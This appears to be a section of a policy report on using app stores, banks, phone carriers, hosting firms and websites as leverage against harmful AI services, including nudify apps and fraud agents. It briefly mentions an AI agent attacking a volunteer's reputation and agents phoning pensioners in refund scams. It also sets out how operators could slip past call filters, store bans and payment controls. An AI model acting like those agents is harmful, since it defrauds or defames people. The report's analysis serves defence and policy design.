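In January 2025 Italy acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had just become popular. The order by Italy's data protection authority, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), gives the sequence:

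- On 28 January the authority asked DeepSeek for information about its use of personal data.
- On 29 January DeepSeek replied that EU data protection law did not apply to it, that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores.
- On 30 January the authority confirmed that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores. The website still worked. New users had trouble registering, which DeepSeek blamed on cyberattacks, but existing users could log in as usual.
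- The same day, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

The app disappeared within two days of the first letter, far faster than any fine could have worked. But DeepSeek says it removed the app itself, so the case doesn't show what happens when a store removes an app against the developer's wishes. It also doesn't show how many Italians stopped using DeepSeek, because the authority checked only whether they could reach it.

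DeepSeek also publishes models for download. An Italian who runs one privately sends no data to China, so an order about DeepSeek's use of personal data does not affect that copy.

When the same authority objected to ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI went further and temporarily cut off access to the service in Italy. Nussbaum cites this as an example of a large company changing what it offers because of regulation. OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe, while DeepSeek told the regulator that it had no plans to enter the Italian market.

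### ClothOff and other "nudify" services

ClothOff turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes. The company behind it is registered in the British Virgin Islands. In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued it, alleging that a classmate had used ClothOff on an Instagram photo of her at the beach. The complaint names two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, as the service's operators. Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* predicts that their location will be the biggest obstacle to the lawsuit, because it makes them hard to serve with court papers. ClothOff says it blocks attempts to make images of minors or of people who haven't consented.

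Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order against ClothOff on 1 October. Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*, list the order's grounds. ClothOff had failed to keep out minors and photos of children, had no proper safeguards for the data of the people in the photos, and put a barely visible "Fake" mark on its images. The order told ClothOff to stop processing Italian users' data at once, but did not require anyone else to stop serving it.

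Intermediaries have restricted ClothOff more than the authority's order could by itself. According to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is*, both major app stores have removed it and most social networks have banned it, but people can still use it on the web and through a Telegram bot. These measures probably make ClothOff harder to find by accident, but they do less to stop a teenager who has heard of it from a classmate.

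San Francisco had more success with other nudify services. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites. By 2 June 2025, ten of the most visited were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some companies that register or manage web addresses had been willing to help take the sites down. One operator, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

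Progress then slowed. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that 11 sites had shut down, "at least in California". That was only one more than eight months earlier. The city had served court papers on eight defendants and settled with two of them. It expected to win by default against at least three others, which had not responded.

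These counts have the same weakness as counts of companies removed from the FCC's register. They don't show how many people moved to another site or how many fake nudes they made there. A site that blocks only Californians is also still available to people elsewhere, and to Californians who connect through a server in another state.

A supplier that several services depend on may be a better target. The New Jersey complaint alleges that several other nudify services rely on ClothOff's API. If that is true, shutting down ClothOff's servers would disrupt those services too, much as disconnecting McColo affected several botnets.

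Europe is now putting pressure on app stores. Euronews' *Ue, entra in vigore il divieto di app che generano deepfake* (2026) reports that an EU ban on apps that create sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their platforms. The stores may have a financial reason to act slowly. Ars Technica's *San Francisco orders Apple, Google to remove nudify apps from app stores* (2026) cites an official estimate that Apple and Google had probably earned millions in fees from these apps.

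### Importers, distributors and deployers in Europe

The AI Act also imposes duties on European companies that import, distribute or use foreign AI systems. These duties apply mainly to high-risk systems, so they are among the obligations the EU has postponed.

| Role | What the company does | Main duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | Puts a foreign company's system on the EU market | Check that the maker has tested and documented the system and appointed a representative in the EU; refuse to sell it if it appears to break the rules |
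| Distributor | Makes the system available further down the chain | Check the safety marking and the paperwork; stop supplying a system that appears to break the rules |
| Deployer | Uses the system in its work | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and stop using it and report it if it appears dangerous |

Unlike the foreign maker, each of these companies has assets in Europe that a regulator can seize. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The importer's duty most resembles the FCC's "know your upstream provider" rule, because the importer must check the foreign company before doing business with it.

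The rules fit a bank that buys a foreign system for judging loan applications. An agent that phones pensioners about a fake refund would probably not count as high-risk. It also needs no importer or distributor, because its operator uses it on victims directly from abroad.

### Banks and payment networks

Most fraudsters need to get paid, and a bank account is harder to replace than a website. The best evidence for this also comes from spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed spam advertisements for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software from the email to the sale. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, identified the sales organisations behind them, and attempted 120 purchases. The card network authorised 76 of the payments, and 56 were completed. Payment records showed which bank had taken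 the money for the seller.

Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, weighted by how heavily spam advertised them rather than by how much people spent on them. The study also found that a seller could replace a web address for a few dollars and move to another host quickly. Switching to a new bank required set-up fees, paperwork and a wait, and few banks were willing to take such customers.

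This finding alone showed only that banks might be a weak point. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked sellers' bank relationships over two years, during which some brand owners targeted this weak point by making test purchases and complaining to the card networks. The networks pressured the sellers' banks, which closed accounts. Some sellers, especially of pirated software, could no longer take card payments or gave up. Others found new banks or began screening customers to keep out test buyers.

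The size of the effect is uncertain because the brand owners chose their own targets instead of assigning them at random. The disruption was still more durable than McColo's, because sellers had to solve the problem again each time a bank closed an account.

Banks have stronger duties than the other companies in the chain, and must already verify who their customers are. Since October 2024, Britain has also required payment companies to reimburse most victims who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's and the recipient's companies split the cost, and transfers abroad aren't covered. A bank that opens accounts for fraudsters therefore loses money even if nobody proves that it knew about the fraud, which gives it the incentive that gatekeeper theory recommends.

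The refund scheme is harder to stop with payment controls than spam was. Spam sellers needed card payments because shoppers expected to pay by card. A frightened pensioner may pay however the caller asks, and victims of the Social Security calls paid by gift card, wire, cash and cryptocurrency. Payment controls also do nothing about harm that earns no money, such as an agent's attack on someone's reputation.

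### Phone companies and calling services

An agent that phones people needs a calling service and then a phone company, so all the rules for robocalls apply to it. The robocall evidence applies most directly to this kind of agent. That evidence includes the sharp fall in car warranty calls after the authorities acted against the callers and their phone companies.

However, agents may make illegal traffic harder to recognise. Phone companies can't hear the calls and instead look for large numbers of very short ones. An agent that keeps people talking for several minutes will produce records that look more like an ordinary business's, especially if it phones a few thousand chosen people instead of millions.

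The calling service can do more, since the customer has an account with it and it may supply the software for the agent's voice. It could check the customer's identity and limit new accounts to a small number of calls. An operator can respond by using a foreign service, a SIM box or a messaging app, but pensioners who only answer the phone are harder to reach through an app.

### The websites that agents act on

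A website, bank or online shop can see what an agent does on its systems and refuse the action. It has a reason to refuse if it would suffer the loss, whereas a gateway provider earns money from the calls it lets through. That reason is weaker when the victim is someone else. GitHub, for instance, lost little when the matplotlib agent attacked a volunteer.

American law gives websites some support in dealing with AI agents but few specific duties. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent, alleging that the agent used customers' accounts, entered password-protected pages and disguised itself as a person browsing. A district court found that the marketplace was likely to win under federal and California computer fraud laws, and barred the agent's access while the case continued. The court rejected the argument that an agent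 automatically has the same permission as the customer it works for.

A court has since suspended that order while the developer appeals, so the law is unsettled. If the marketplace wins, websites will have a stronger legal basis for refusing agents. That would help against companies with a known name and address, but much less against an operator abroad, who could ignore the judgment.

Federal agencies have mostly offered advice. The cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners have issued guidance urging organisations that adopt agents to give them as little access as possible, keep logs and have people oversee them. In June 2026, the president also ordered the Justice Department to prioritise cases in which people use agents to break into computers, but prosecutors would still have to reach the operator.

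Websites may have more success with controls that don't depend on recognising an agent. A bank could delay the first large payment to a new recipient by a day, and a software project could require a second person to approve each change. Such controls also slow down honest users, but an operator can't avoid them by changing identity.

### No single entry point, and fewer actions needed

A phone call from abroad has to enter the American phone network through a gateway company, whereas an AI agent abroad can reach an American website over many networks, none of which has to examine its requests. Companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic for many websites, come closest to being gateways for agents. But each website decides whether to use one and what to block, so an agent blocked by one site can try another.

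The number of attempts also matters in a different way. If each robocall has the same small chance of finding a victim, blocking 90% of calls prevents about 90% of the losses. An agent that wants to break into a company may need to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success:

| Attempts before blocking | Chance of at least one success | Chance if blocking stops 90% of attempts |
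|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 40% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 99.4% |

The same filter greatly reduces the danger from an operator who makes ten attempts but hardly reduces it from one who makes a thousand. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent can learn from its failures and a website can fix a flaw after noticing the first attack. Even so, a regulator that judges a measure by how much agent traffic it removes could think it was succeeding while the worst attacks still got through.

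For this kind of harm, the victim's own defences matter more than the volume of traffic. Cutting off the operator can still help if it happens before the agent has found a way in.

### Over-blocking and other costs

Blocking by internet address can cut off innocent services, because many customers of a hosting company may share one address. Italy's Piracy Shield, which makes internet providers block pirated content, briefly blocked part of Google Drive in October 2024. Glyn Moody, who campaigns against strict copyright enforcement, wrote for Techdirt in June 2026 that academic research from late 2025 had found economic, technical and operational harm from the system, and that Italy's government seemed to have ignored its critics. The technical problem would be the same if Italy blocked fraud this way.

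A ban can also be written too broadly. Minnesota's law against nudify services covers images of the inner thigh and applies even if the person pictured agreed. Mike Masnick complained about both provisions in Techdirt in September 2026, after a judge ruled against a challenge by Musk's AI company. App stores and model companies that fear liability under such a law may also refuse harmless pictures, just as a cautious gateway provider might refuse calls from a bank's overseas call centre.

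Foreign users would bear much of the burden. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required identity checks for foreign customers, including researchers and small businesses without documents that an American company could easily verify. A fraudster with a stolen American identity might have avoided those checks. The November 2026 chip rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many transactions with companies headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian cloud company therefore must complete paperwork that an American competitor in Brazil may avoid.

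Costs that are the same for every customer hurt small companies most. If an identity check costs $5 (an invented figure), it uses up a month's income from a customer who rents a $5-a-month server, but only a thousandth of the income from one who pays $5,000 a month. Small hosts might stop serving hobbyists or foreigners, or leave the market to the largest cloud companies. A lighter rule could require checks only for customers who want to do something risky, such as placing thousands of calls or renting many powerful chips. Fraudsters would then try to stay just below the limit, which would at least make them spread their work over more accounts.

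### Leverage and likely bypasses

| Intermediary | Leverage | Likely bypass | Nearest robocall evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Reads the instructions; can refuse them or close the account | A downloaded model, or work split among several companies | Lingo Telecom, which knew its customer but accepted a general promise about the numbers it used |
| Cloud or hosting company | Knows who pays; can switch off the computer | A host abroad, or an account under a stolen identity | Removal of 1,388 phone companies from the FCC's register, with no clear effect on total calls |
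| App store | Can remove an app from a whole country | A website or a bot on a messaging service | Britain's blocking of spoofed landline numbers, after which callers seemed to switch to mobile numbers |
| Bank or payment network | Can close an account that is slow to replace | Gift cards, cash, cryptocurrency or a less careful bank | Arrests of the people who collected money for the Mumbai call centres, in the same month as the raids; reports of tax impostors fell by over 90% |
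| Phone company or calling service | Can block calls and limit new accounts | Front companies, SIM boxes or messaging apps | Action against the car warranty group, after which such calls fell by about 80% |
| Website that the agent acts on | Sees the action; can refuse or delay it | Posing as a person, stolen logins or a less protected site | Finland's roaming check, which stops a false number without identifying the caller |
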